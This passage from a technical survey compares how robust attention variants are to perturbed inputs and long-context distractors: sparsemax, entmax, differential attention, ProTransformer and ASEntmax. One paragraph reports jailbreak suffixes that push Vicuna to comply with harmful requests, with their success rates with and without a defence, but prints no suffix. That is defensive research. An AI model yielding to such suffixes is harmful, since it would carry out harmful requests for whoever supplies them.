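| Model | Range ±1 | Range ±5 | Range ±10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Softmax, flattened completely after training | 0.27 | 8.93 | 40.75 |
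| Softmax, trained with flatter attention | 0.000007 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.000004 | 4.29 | 28.06 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 4.57 | 32.93 |
| No attention, averages the examples | 0.00007 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with built-in regression | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Neither flatter nor sparser attention restored accuracy. The model without attention also failed, so concentrated attention can't be the whole explanation. Building a regression formula into the network worked, and training on a wider range also helped a lot. When training included inputs and coefficients up to ±5, the error at ±5 was only 0.03.

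However, Naim and colleagues measured the narrowing with query positions out of range and tested the remedies with slopes and intercepts out of range. Flattening attention might still help when the query position is out of range.

### What this means for sparse attention

Top-k attention, sparsemax and entmax choose tokens separately for each query, so all the queries can choose the same ones. When most queries already attend to the same few tokens, which show up as dark stripes in the attention map, these methods would remove the faint weights between the stripes and make the layer depend even more on those few tokens. If noise then moved the stripes, no weight would be left on the original tokens to soften the change. Entmax also has little to improve when attention is already well placed. For example, it lowered CLIP's segmentation scores in tests by Zohra and colleagues.

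ADL pushes tokens towards narrow but different selections, so its success is evidence that crowded columns harm robustness, not that sparse rows do. The stability theorem for top-k attention is consistent with this, since crowded columns weaken its guarantee. TAP is harder to reconcile with sparsity because it brings more of the image into each token. But it averages before the attention step, so a model could pool neighbouring patches and then select among the results.

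## Do noise-cancelling and outlier-resistant attention withstand perturbed inputs?

Top-k attention, sparsemax and entmax all select tokens by score, so they fail when noise gives the wrong tokens the highest scores. Differential attention and ProTransformer use additional information. Differential attention computes a second set of attention weights and subtracts it from the first to cancel noise that appears in both. ProTransformer compares the tokens' values and discounts those that lie far from the rest. Researchers have tested both designs mostly on adversarially perturbed inputs, so the results provide less evidence about ordinary corruption.

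### Subtracting a second attention map

In *Differential Transformer*, each head splits its queries and keys into two groups and computes a softmax attention map from each:

$$A_1 = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad A_2 = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The head then outputs $(A_1 - \lambda A_2)V$, where $\lambda$ is a learned number. The subtraction comes from the differential amplifier, a circuit that outputs the difference between two signals, which cancels interference present in both. *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) calls $A_1$ the signal map and $A_2$ the noise map, and proposes a variant with more heads for $A_1$ than for $A_2$.

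In the earlier example, five tokens had softmax weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.04, and only the first two were relevant. If the noise map gives the same tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\lambda = 0.25$, the differences are 0.48, 0.28, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01. The subtraction reduces the three irrelevant tokens' share from 19% of the weight to almost none. This works because the noise map put most of its weight on irrelevant tokens. If it had put most of its weight on the first token, the subtraction would have removed signal instead.

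*DiffCLIP* (2025), which builds differential attention into CLIP, describes the resulting maps as often sparser and more focused. They are not strictly sparse, because a weight is exactly zero only if the two terms are equal. A token with a negative weight still affects the output, since the head subtracts its value. Noise in any token can therefore still reach the output, though often with little effect.

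Researchers disagree about why the subtraction helps. *NDT* (2026) argues that it helps because the two attention maps can specialise in different aspects of the input, and proposes combining them constructively instead of using one to cancel the other.

### What the original experiments measured

The original tests of differential attention used language models and unperturbed text. In one retrieval task, an ordinary transformer gave 0.09 of its attention to the answer and 0.49 to irrelevant text, while the differential model gave 0.40 to the answer and 0.01 to irrelevant text. When the model had to retrieve two facts from a text containing six similar ones, accuracy was 85% with differential attention and 55% without it. Across six summarisation and question-answering datasets, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged accurate and free of invented content was 7 to 19 percentage points higher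 with differential attention, although each dataset contributed only 100 examples.

Differential attention also improved general language modelling. According to the fitted curves in *Differential Transformer*, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with 11 billion. Some of the improvement in retrieval may therefore come from a better model overall. Reordering the examples in a prompt also affected the differential model's accuracy much less than the ordinary model's. This is a form of robustness, but the test only rearranged clean text.

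The closest thing to a noise test was rounding the attention scores to fewer bits. The differential model with 4-bit scores did about as well as the ordinary one with 6-bit scores, probably because its largest score was 39, compared with 318 in the ordinary model. With this method of rounding, a smaller maximum means smaller rounding errors. So the result doesn't show that subtraction cancels errors already in the input.

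### The second version

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each token and head, whereas all heads in a layer share one $\lambda$ in the original design. The two maps in a pair now share keys as well as values, so they differ only in their queries.

The revision also removes a step that normalised each head's output. If a head spread its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens with unrelated values, that step magnified the output about 90 times, which made large training runs unstable. The step presumably also magnified any noise in the output.

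At one trillion training tokens, the new version's loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's. It was also lower than that of an ordinary transformer with extra heads to match the number of parameters. Ye and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a differential head's ability to output almost nothing when no token is relevant, which a softmax head can't do and which is separate from noise cancellation. When they published these results in January 2026, the experiments were still running and had not yet covered long contexts or perturbed inputs.

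The new version generates text about as fast as an ordinary transformer. The original was slower in practice, and *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) notes that it needed much more computation and memory than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters.

### When subtraction amplifies a disturbance

Subtraction cancels a disturbance only if the disturbance moves both maps in the same way. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, work out what happens otherwise. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to a small change in the input, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The gradient of the difference is $g_1 - \lambda g_2$, and its squared length is

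$$\|g_1 - \lambda g_2\|^2 = \|g_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|g_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\|g_1\|\|g_2\|\cos\theta.$$

Writing $\rho = \|g_2\|/\|g_1\|$, the subtraction multiplies the sensitivity of the signal map by

$$\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2\rho^2 - 2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}.$$

The table gives this factor for gradients of equal size ($\rho = 1$).

| Direction of the two gradients | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
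| Same | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Orthogonal | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Opposite | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.80 |

Suppose $\lambda = 0.8$ and a disturbance raises a token's weight by 0.1 in both maps. Their weighted difference changes by only 0.02. If the disturbance instead raises the weight by 0.1 in the signal map and lowers it by the same amount in the noise map, the difference changes by 0.18. Cancellation therefore requires the two maps to respond fairly similarly to the disturbance. At this $\lambda$, the subtraction reduces sensitivity only if the angle between their gradients is less than about 66 degrees.

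Takahashi and colleagues argue that training pushes the gradients of the two attention maps in opposite directions. To sharpen attention on an object, the signal map should give the object more weight and the noise map less. Features that reveal the object will then move the two maps in opposite directions, and an attacker can exploit this response. The argument is plausible but not a proof, so they also measured the angle between the gradients. In single-layer vision transformers with differential attention, the gradients opposed each other ($\cos\theta < 0$) most of the time. In DiffCLIP, this was most common in the first layer.

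The formula gives the sensitivity of differential attention relative to its own signal map. Comparing it with ordinary attention also requires the signal map's sensitivity relative to an ordinary attention map. If the signal map were half as sensitive as an ordinary map, differential attention would be 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times as sensitive as ordinary attention, even with exactly opposite gradients.

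The paper then gives a bound on the ratio of the two models' local Lipschitz constants, which measure the largest change in the attention map per unit of change in the input. The proof doesn't establish this bound, because it divides one upper bound by another. For example, if one quantity is at most 10 and another is at most 5, the first can still be far more than twice the second.

The measurements are more convincing on this point. When Takahashi and colleagues added random noise to images, the attention maps changed more in models with differential attention than in ordinary ones, especially in layers with a large $\lambda$. This is their closest test to ordinary corruption, but it measured how much the attention maps changed rather than whether the predictions were wrong.

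### Attacks on differential attention

In their main experiments, Takahashi and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then searched for perturbations that changed a model's prediction. A perturbation budget of 1/255 lets each colour value change by at most one of its 255 brightness steps, which people cannot see.

With a single layer, the differential model was easier to attack than the ordinary one on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of attacks at 1/255 depended heavily on the initial value of $\lambda$.

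| Initial λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack success (%) | 40.7 | 67.7 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 49.6 | 41.6 |

The sensitivity formula explains the rise up to 0.8 but not the fall after it. If the gradients are opposed and fixed in size, sensitivity should keep growing with $\lambda$. But the gradients may change, and so may $\lambda$ itself, which the model adjusts during training. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a very large $\lambda$ cancels too much, but they didn't track $\lambda$ during training to check.

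The result at $\lambda = 0.8$ may also overstate the danger of the original design, in which $\lambda$ starts at 0.2 in the first layer and approaches 0.8 only in deep layers. A single-layer model with that design would start at 0.2, well below any value in the table.

Choosing a smaller initial $\lambda$ looks like a defence that barely reduces clean accuracy. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 halved the attack success rate, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.1%. Adversarial training, which includes perturbed images in the training data, reduced clean accuracy far more. Training with perturbations of 1/255 brought attack success down to about the same level, 43.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 73.8%. In the original language-model experiments, the initial value of $\lambda$ also made little difference to clean performance.

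The results for the pretrained models were less clear. DiffCLIP was consistently easier to attack than CLIP on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, but the differences on ImageNet were small. Takahashi and colleagues deliberately left out natural distribution shifts and physical noise, so high attack success alone doesn't show that differential attention does badly in conditions such as fog.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, report a more favourable result for a two-layer differential transformer trained to recognise eight kinds of radio jamming from images of the signal's frequencies over time. When the jamming was faint compared with the other signals and background noise (−8 decibels), the model was 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary transformer. It also held up best under a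 single-step attack with a budget of 3/255. Its accuracy on the strongest signals was about 95% at that budget but fell to about 40% at 14/255. This is modest evidence for robustness, because the training data covered the same noise levels as the test data and single-step attacks are relatively weak. Still, it suggests that the vulnerability seen in the CIFAR experiments can be avoided.

### Does depth cancel more noise?

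A network with several differential layers could cancel part of a disturbance at each layer. In the CIFAR experiments, Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers. At an attack budget of 1/255, attacks succeeded less often as the differential models got deeper, and the deeper ones resisted better than ordinary transformers. At 4/255 the advantage disappeared, and attacks usually succeeded against both kinds of model.

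The proposed explanation is that each layer amplifies a disturbance by a factor $L_{\text{diff}}$ but also cancels part of it, leaving a share $\alpha$. After $D$ layers, the bound on the disturbance has grown by

$$(\alpha L_{\text{diff}})^D \quad \text{with differential attention, and} \quad (L_{\text{base}})^D \quad \text{with ordinary attention.}$$

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that differential attention is more fragile below some depth and more robust above it. This doesn't follow from the formula, because raising two positive numbers to the same power doesn't change which is larger, whatever the depth. If $\alpha L_{\text{diff}}$ is smaller than $L_{\text{base}}$, differential attention already has the better bound with a single layer.

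A crossover could occur if cancellation began only in the second layer. With $L_{\text{diff}} = 1.5$, $L_{\text{base}} = 1.2$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the differential model would be worse after one layer (1.5 against 1.2) and better after two (1.35 against 1.44). But the paper only assumes that $\alpha$ is below 1 for differential attention and about 1 for ordinary attention, and does not derive or measure either value. The improvement with depth has therefore been found experimentally but not yet well explained.

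It may not be general either. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, attacks at 1/255 still succeeded more often against a four-layer differential model than against an ordinary one (28.2% vs. 23.1%). At 4/255 they succeeded slightly less often against the differential model (63.2% vs. 64.9%), which is the reverse of the pattern in the deeper CIFAR models. DiffCLIP, whose image encoder has 12 layers, was still the more vulnerable model on COCO.

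### Discounting outlying values

Differential attention changes the weights but has no way to tell whether a token's value is damaged. ProTransformer, introduced by Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, tries to catch such damage by comparing the values with one another. It starts from the fact that the ordinary attention output is the solution to a weighted least-squares problem. Given attention weights $a_j$ and values $v_j$, the weighted average is the vector $z$ that minimises

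$$\sum_j a_j \|v_j - z\|^2.$$

Squaring the distances gives outliers a lot of influence. A token three times as far away as another contributes nine times as much to the sum, so the best $z$ moves a long way towards it. Statisticians have the same problem with ordinary averages, and one solution is a penalty that stops growing beyond some distance $\gamma$. ProTransformer's most successful version on small and medium-sized models uses such a penalty, the minimax concave penalty. The method begins with the ordinary attention output and repeatedly applies

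$$w_j = \max\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\ 0\right), \qquad z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}.$$

Tokens close to the current output gain influence, and those farther away than $\gamma$ get a weight of exactly zero. This makes the attention sparse, but distances between values, rather than attention scores, determine which weights are zero.

Suppose three tokens have values of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 and attention weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. A damaged token has a value of 6 and the highest weight, 0.30. Ordinary attention outputs 2.53. Top-k attention would do worse, because it would keep the damaged token and drop others. Outlier-resistant attention with $\gamma = 3$ gives the damaged token zero weight, because it is 3.47 away from the ordinary output, farther than $\gamma$. After one step the output is 1.06, close to the 1.04 that the other three tokens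 would give alone.

The method relies on the undamaged tokens having most of the weight. If the damaged token had a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the initial output would be 4.51. The damaged token would then be closest to that output, so the method would discard the three undamaged tokens and output 6. An adversarial patch that attracts most of the attention could cause this failure.

A relevant token can also be an outlier, for instance the only patch that shows a small object against a plain background. If fog changes all the values in a similar way, none stands out. Outlier-resistant attention is therefore best suited to damage in a minority of tokens, such as a few altered words.

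### Results without retraining

ProTransformer can replace the attention in a trained model without further training. Hou and colleagues tested it on news classification with four language models of the BERT family, using TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. ProTransformer raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 19.7% to 39.2% and lowered its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. The other three models gained between 11 and 28 points under attack. Adversarial training alone brought BERT to 42.1% under attack, and adding ProTransformer brought it to 56.8%, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

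The measurements inside BERT fit the proposed mechanism. On film reviews, the words the attacker inserted tended to have values farther from the clean attention output than those of the words they replaced. The added computation from three steps of reweighting increased BERT's time per run from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

For images, the gains depend heavily on the settings. The table shows a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, a multi-step attack, at three budgets.

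| Reweighting steps | γ | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (ordinary) | – | 98.7 | 34.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 98.0 | 67.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 92.6 | 77.4 | 43.3 | 28.9 |
| 9 | 4 | 90.8 | 75.6 | 48.1 | 33.2 |

The paper's headline result combines the best figures from different settings: 98.4% on clean images, 77.4% at 1/255 and 48.1% at 4/255. No single setting achieved all three. Gaining about 32 points at 1/255 while losing less than one point of clean accuracy is still impressive, but strong resistance to larger perturbations reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 8 points.

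There is also reason to doubt the highest figures. PGD should do more damage than the single-step FGSM attack, and it did against the ordinary model, which kept 34.6% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 and 60.4% under FGSM. But ProTransformer with six steps kept 77.4% under PGD and 76.0% under FGSM. As with ASAC, the learned attention controller, the defence may have made the gradients harder to follow, which hard cutoffs like the one at $\gamma$ can do. A better attack might find more errors.

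In the language-model experiments, the defence helped much less against attacks aimed at the defended model than against attacks prepared for the ordinary one. Hou and colleagues tested Vicuna, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, against text suffixes designed to make it comply with harmful requests. They used a gentler penalty because the one in the table reduced large language models' clean accuracy too much. With one setting, suffixes prepared against the ordinary model succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 91.8% without the defence. When the attack targeted the defended model directly, it succeeded up to 78.6% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary model.

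The method held up better against direct attacks on graph attention networks, which classify items in a network by attending to their neighbours. In a set of scientific papers linked by citations, an attacker altered the links, with a budget of up to 40%. At 40%, accuracy averaged 66.5% with outlier-resistant attention and 56.7% with ordinary attention over five random data splits. Accuracy without an attack was also slightly higher, at 84.6% against 83.5%. False links give a paper unrelated neighbours, whose values are likely to stand out from those of its real ones.

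## Does sparser attention help language models ignore irrelevant text?

Sparse attention should suit long texts, where irrelevant passages are usually uncorrupted but can outnumber relevant ones by thousands to one. The distribution shift here comes from inputs that are longer than those in training, or that contain more distractors or more misleading ones. Sparse attention can help a great deal when the irrelevant text is easy to tell apart from the answer, but the results are much less consistent when the two look alike.

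### Why softmax weights must disperse

Veličković and colleagues call the thinning of softmax weights dispersion, and prove that a long enough input makes it unavoidable. Suppose that all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$. The exponential of any score is at most $e^M$, and the sum over $n$ tokens is at least $n e^m$, so no weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^M}{n e^m} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

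If $\delta$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, every weight shrinks towards zero, including the highest.

The rest of the proof shows that $\delta$ can't keep growing as the input gets longer. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the network lie in a bounded region. The feedforward layers are continuous functions, which map such a region to another bounded region. Self-attention outputs weighted averages of the values, and an average can't lie outside the region that the values span. Applied layer by layer, this argument bounds every query and key, and therefore every score, whatever the length of the text. The theorem doesn't apply to heads that subtract a penalty proportional to the distance between two tokens, because their scores have no lower limit, but the penalty makes these heads ignore distant text.

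To keep 90% of the weight on one token when the others tie, its lead must be

$$\log\left(9(n-1)\right),$$

which is 9.1 points for 1,000 tokens and 13.7 for 100,000. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores in the Gemma models was under 6 points.

With entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$, a lead of 2 points gives the top token all the weight at any length, for the same reason that sparsemax has a one-point cutoff. If the top token's score is $z$, its weight is $(z/2 - \tau)^2$. This can't exceed one, so the threshold $\tau$ is at least $z/2 - 1$, and tokens scoring $z - 2$ or less get no weight. With a smaller lead $g$, the top token still gets at least $(g/2)^2$ of the weight, because $\tau$ is below half the runner-up's score whenever the runner-up has any weight. A lead of 1 point therefore guarantees 25%, however many tokens compete.

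Entmax can still spread attention over many tokens if their scores are close together. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that it stays concentrated as long as the number of tokens with nonzero weight grows more slowly than the input length $n$, roughly as $n$ raised to a power below 1. Whether this condition holds depends on the scores the model learns.

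A simple test is to train a model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16, then give it larger sets. With softmax, accuracy falls from 98.6% on 16 items to 22.6% on 4,096. In the comparison by Vasylenko and colleagues, entmax reached 36.8% on the largest sets with $\alpha = 1.5$ and 53.4% with $\alpha = 16$, but only 28.1% with $\alpha = 64$. Keeping only the top two scores gave 48.3%. Giving some items zero attention weight therefore helps, but even the best of these methods is wrong on almost half of the largest sets.

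### Adjusting the temperature to the length

Entmax with a fixed temperature can also become too sparse. As the number of tokens grows, the highest score tends to lie further above the rest, and the cutoff rises with it. For $n$ independent Gaussian scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. With $\sigma = 1$, that gives 5.8 points for 64 tokens and 9.4 for 65,536.

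Vasylenko and colleagues therefore propose ASEntmax (adaptive-scalable entmax), which multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the input's length:

$$p = \text{entmax}\left(\left(\delta + \beta(\log n)^{\gamma}\right) z\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant, usually 1, and no longer denotes the score range. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the query token using learned weights. A positive $\gamma$ sharpens attention as the text grows, and a negative one softens it. With $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the factor exactly cancels the growth in the range of Gaussian scores.

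The most striking results come from a recall task, in which the model reads a long list of keys and values and must then give the values for four of the keys. Small transformers were trained on inputs of at most 64 tokens and tested on inputs up to 1,024 times as long. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which each model got all four values right. It includes SSMax (scalable softmax), which multiplies the scores by a learned constant times $\log n$ before applying softmax.

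| Attention | 64 tokens | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 100.0 | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| SSMax | 99.9 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 |
| Softmax with ASEntmax's scaling | 100.0 | 98.7 | 85.2 | 21.7 |
| Top-32 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| ASEntmax, α = 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 |

Neither the scaling nor entmax is enough alone. At the greatest length, adding the scaling to softmax gains 19 points, switching to entmax gains 6, and doing both gains 92. Top-k attention failed at much shorter lengths, falling from 99.9% at 256 tokens to 6.2% at 1,024, so exact zeros clearly don't guarantee robustness to length.

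ASEntmax also far outperformed softmax at reversing sequences, scoring 96.4% against 0% at four times the training length. On copying, the gain was small. At 64 times the training length, ASEntmax copied 86.6% of sequences correctly and softmax 85.5%, while SSMax reached 95.8% and entmax with a fixed temperature failed completely. Vasylenko and colleagues suspect that copying needs broader attention. Consistent with this, every head in the ASEntmax model learned a negative $\gamma$. On sorting, ASEntmax led at four times the training length, but every method scored zero at eight times.

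These figures are closer to the methods' best performance than to their typical performance. Vasylenko and colleagues reported the best model from three random seeds and several learning rates, and generally picked the training checkpoint that did best at eight times the training length. The results also depend on how the model represents word order. In the main tests, half the attention heads used a distance penalty (ALiBi) and the other half had no position information. With rotary encoding, the usual choice in current language models, ASEntmax's accuracy on the recall task had already fallen to 0.8% at 256 tokens.

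### Retrieval at eight times the training length

Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on ordinary text, in passages of 2,048 tokens. They tested the models on two tasks from RULER, a collection of synthetic long-text tests. In both tasks, the model must find a number hidden in a long text. The rest of the text consists of a few repeated filler sentences in the easier task and essays in the harder one.

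| Attention | Filler, 2K tokens (%) | Filler, 16K (%) | Essays, 2K (%) | Essays, 4K (%) | Essays, 8K (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| SSMax | 99.8 | 75.2 | 99.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | 99.8 | 1.2 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 100.0 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

At eight times the training length, ASEntmax still found the number in repeated filler almost every time. Most of its gain over softmax comes from adjusting for length, since entmax with a fixed temperature did no better than softmax, and SSMax achieved three quarters of the gain without setting any attention weights to zero. When the filler was essays, ASEntmax's accuracy fell to 25.4% at only four times the training length.

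A variant of rotary encoding adapted for longer texts changed the ranking. With it, fixed-temperature entmax found the number in 16,000 tokens of filler every time, compared with 94.0% of the time for ASEntmax, which learns its temperature. In 8,000 tokens of essays, the rates were 32.4% and 7.2%. Both methods beat softmax, but learning the temperature evidently doesn't improve every model.

Sparse attention's advantage was steadier on ordinary long documents. On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens, perplexity was 12.7 with softmax, 10.1 with entmax and 10.0 with ASEntmax. On short-text tests such as commonsense questions, the methods performed about equally well.

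### A small share of hard distractors

Repeated filler is about the easiest text to ignore. Search engines return passages that are harder to ignore because they are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how much these hard distractors matter. They hid a passage containing the answer to a question among easy and hard distractors, and varied the mix while keeping the total length fixed. The easy distractors repeated a few sentences about grass and sky. The hard ones were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, excluding any that gave the answer.

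Gao and colleagues studied the "retrieval heads" in Llama-3.1-8B, the 1–2% of heads that attend most strongly to the passage with the answer. These heads scored that passage 7 to 10 points above easy distractors but only 2 to 3 points above hard ones. The two margins differed by 5.83 points on average, so a hard distractor token adds about $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ times as much to the softmax sum as an easy one. If 10% of the distractors are hard, they account for about 97% of the distractors' total weight.

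This also explains why the first few do most of the damage. Let $p$ be the share of distractors that are hard and $r$ the ratio of 340. In a long text, the attention on the answer is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + p(r - 1)}$$

of what it would be with only easy distractors. That is 23% when 1% of the distractors are hard, 3% when 10% are, and 0.3% when all are. The ratio is only a rough guide, since it comes from exponentiating average scores, and a few high-scoring tokens can dominate a softmax sum. The gap between the margins also shrank from 8.0 points to 4.1 as the share of hard distractors rose from 1% to 90%.

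Accuracy follows a similar curve but falls much less than attention does. Each figure in the table is based on 200 questions, with texts of 128,000 tokens. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts.

| Hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, Natural Questions (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA (%) |
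|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 87.0 | 55.5 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 35.0 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 51.0 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 29.0 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 29.5 | 41.0 | 46.5 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 48.0 |

In these four columns, the first 10% of hard distractors cause between 58% and all of the total loss, compared with the 10% they would cause if the harm grew in proportion to their number. Hard distractors do more harm in longer contexts. With only 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 89.0% of the Natural Questions correctly with no hard distractors and 82.5% when all the distractors were hard.

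Since softmax gives the hard distractors so much weight, Gao and colleagues tried sharpening it by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 in the trained Llama-3.1-8B. This should favour the passage with the highest scores, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the model had adapted to a temperature of 1 during training. The result is therefore evidence against changing the temperature after training, but not against training with a different one, as ASEntmax does.

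Another of their experiments suggests that the softmax sum isn't the whole explanation. Starting from about 131,000 tokens, they removed either hard distractors or random Wikipedia passages in steps. As the text shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about equally in both cases, even though removing only random passages left all 26,000 tokens of hard distractors in place. Removing hard distractors had a clear extra benefit only once almost none were left. If hard distractors had been taking nearly all the attention, removing random passages should have helped little. So either random passages compete for attention much more strongly than repeated filler does, or long text lowers accuracy in some other way.

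### What a threshold leaves in

Entmax drops tokens that score well below the highest-scoring one, but it can keep hard distractors because their scores are close to the highest. Suppose a relevant token competes with 10 hard distractor tokens that score 1 point lower and 990 easy ones that score 8 points lower. Softmax gives the relevant token 20% of the weight, the hard distractors 73% and the easy ones 7%. Entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ removes all 990 easy tokens and none of the hard ones. The relevant token gets 52% of the weight, and the hard distractors share the other 48%.

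That is still a large improvement, and most of it comes from how entmax divides the weight among the tokens that remain. Removing the easy tokens contributes little, since softmax over the remaining tokens would give the relevant token only 21% of the weight. The improvement depends on the relevant token scoring highest. If a hard distractor scored 2 points higher, entmax would give the relevant token no weight.

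The margins in Llama-3.1-8B are averages over whole passages, while entmax's cutoff applies to single tokens. If every token had its passage's average margin, even hard distractors would fall at or beyond the cutoff. But a passage that repeats the question's key words probably contains some tokens that score about as high as the answer.

Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, tested this kind of selection directly by putting three short passages into the same prompt. The passages were identical except for one token, which was the right answer, a wrong answer or filler. A sparse method that keeps the highest-scoring blocks of text kept the right and the wrong answer about equally often, and both far more often than the filler. This is unsurprising because the passages were so alike, but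 it shows that a selector can favour text that looks like an answer without favouring the correct answer.

Selection could even increase the wrong answer's influence, because less text then competes with it for attention. In Qwen3-8B on a key-value lookup task, the wrong answer had less influence than under dense attention when the method dropped a quarter of the blocks, but more when it dropped three quarters. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had less influence in both cases. Average accuracy can hide such changes when they go in opposite directions.

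### Adjusting softmax or pruning documents

A million tokens of text can contain thousands of hard distractors. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, many of them chosen to resemble the right one. On web search queries, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. The accuracy of Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

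In a key layer of the small model, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a signal of similar strength that came almost entirely from the wrong documents.

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three remedies. One adds a learned constant to the softmax sum (a "sink"), so that a head can leave some of its weight unused. Another is SSMax. If the right document leads each of $N$ others by $\Delta$ points, multiplying the scores by $s\log N$ gives it a weight of about

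$$\frac{1}{1 + N^{1 - s\Delta}}.$$

This stays high as $N$ grows only if $s\Delta > 1$. At the starting value of $s = 0.43$, the lead $\Delta$ must be more than 2.3 points. The third remedy, document-level pruning, ranks the documents by their attention scores in layer 16 and lets later layers attend only to the 256 highest-scoring ones.

| Method | Web search, 10,000 documents (%) | Natural Questions, 8,607 (%) | HotpotQA, 10,000 (%) |
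|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sink | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| SSMax | 16.5 | 30.3 | 56.8 |
| Pruning | 18.8 | 34.6 | 78.5 |
| SSMax and pruning | 20.5 | 34.3 | 72.5 |
| Separate search model | 20.2 | 39.6 | 79.5 |

Pruning did better than SSMax on all three datasets, most clearly on HotpotQA. It was also the simplest way to avoid the shift in length, because later layers processed exactly as many documents as in training. SSMax needs no shortlist and recovered much of the same loss, but with 10,000 documents, the right document still received only 1.9% of the attention in the key layer.

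The gap was wider on LIMIT, a set of short biographies on which ordinary search models do poorly. With 10,000 biographies, the model's first choice was right 1.3% of the time with SSMax alone and 13.5% of the time when pruning was added. These results are good evidence that selecting documents by content helps when a text is far longer than those in training. However, they come from small models trained only for retrieval, and accuracy with pruning still fell steadily as the collections grew.

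### Language models built with sparse attention

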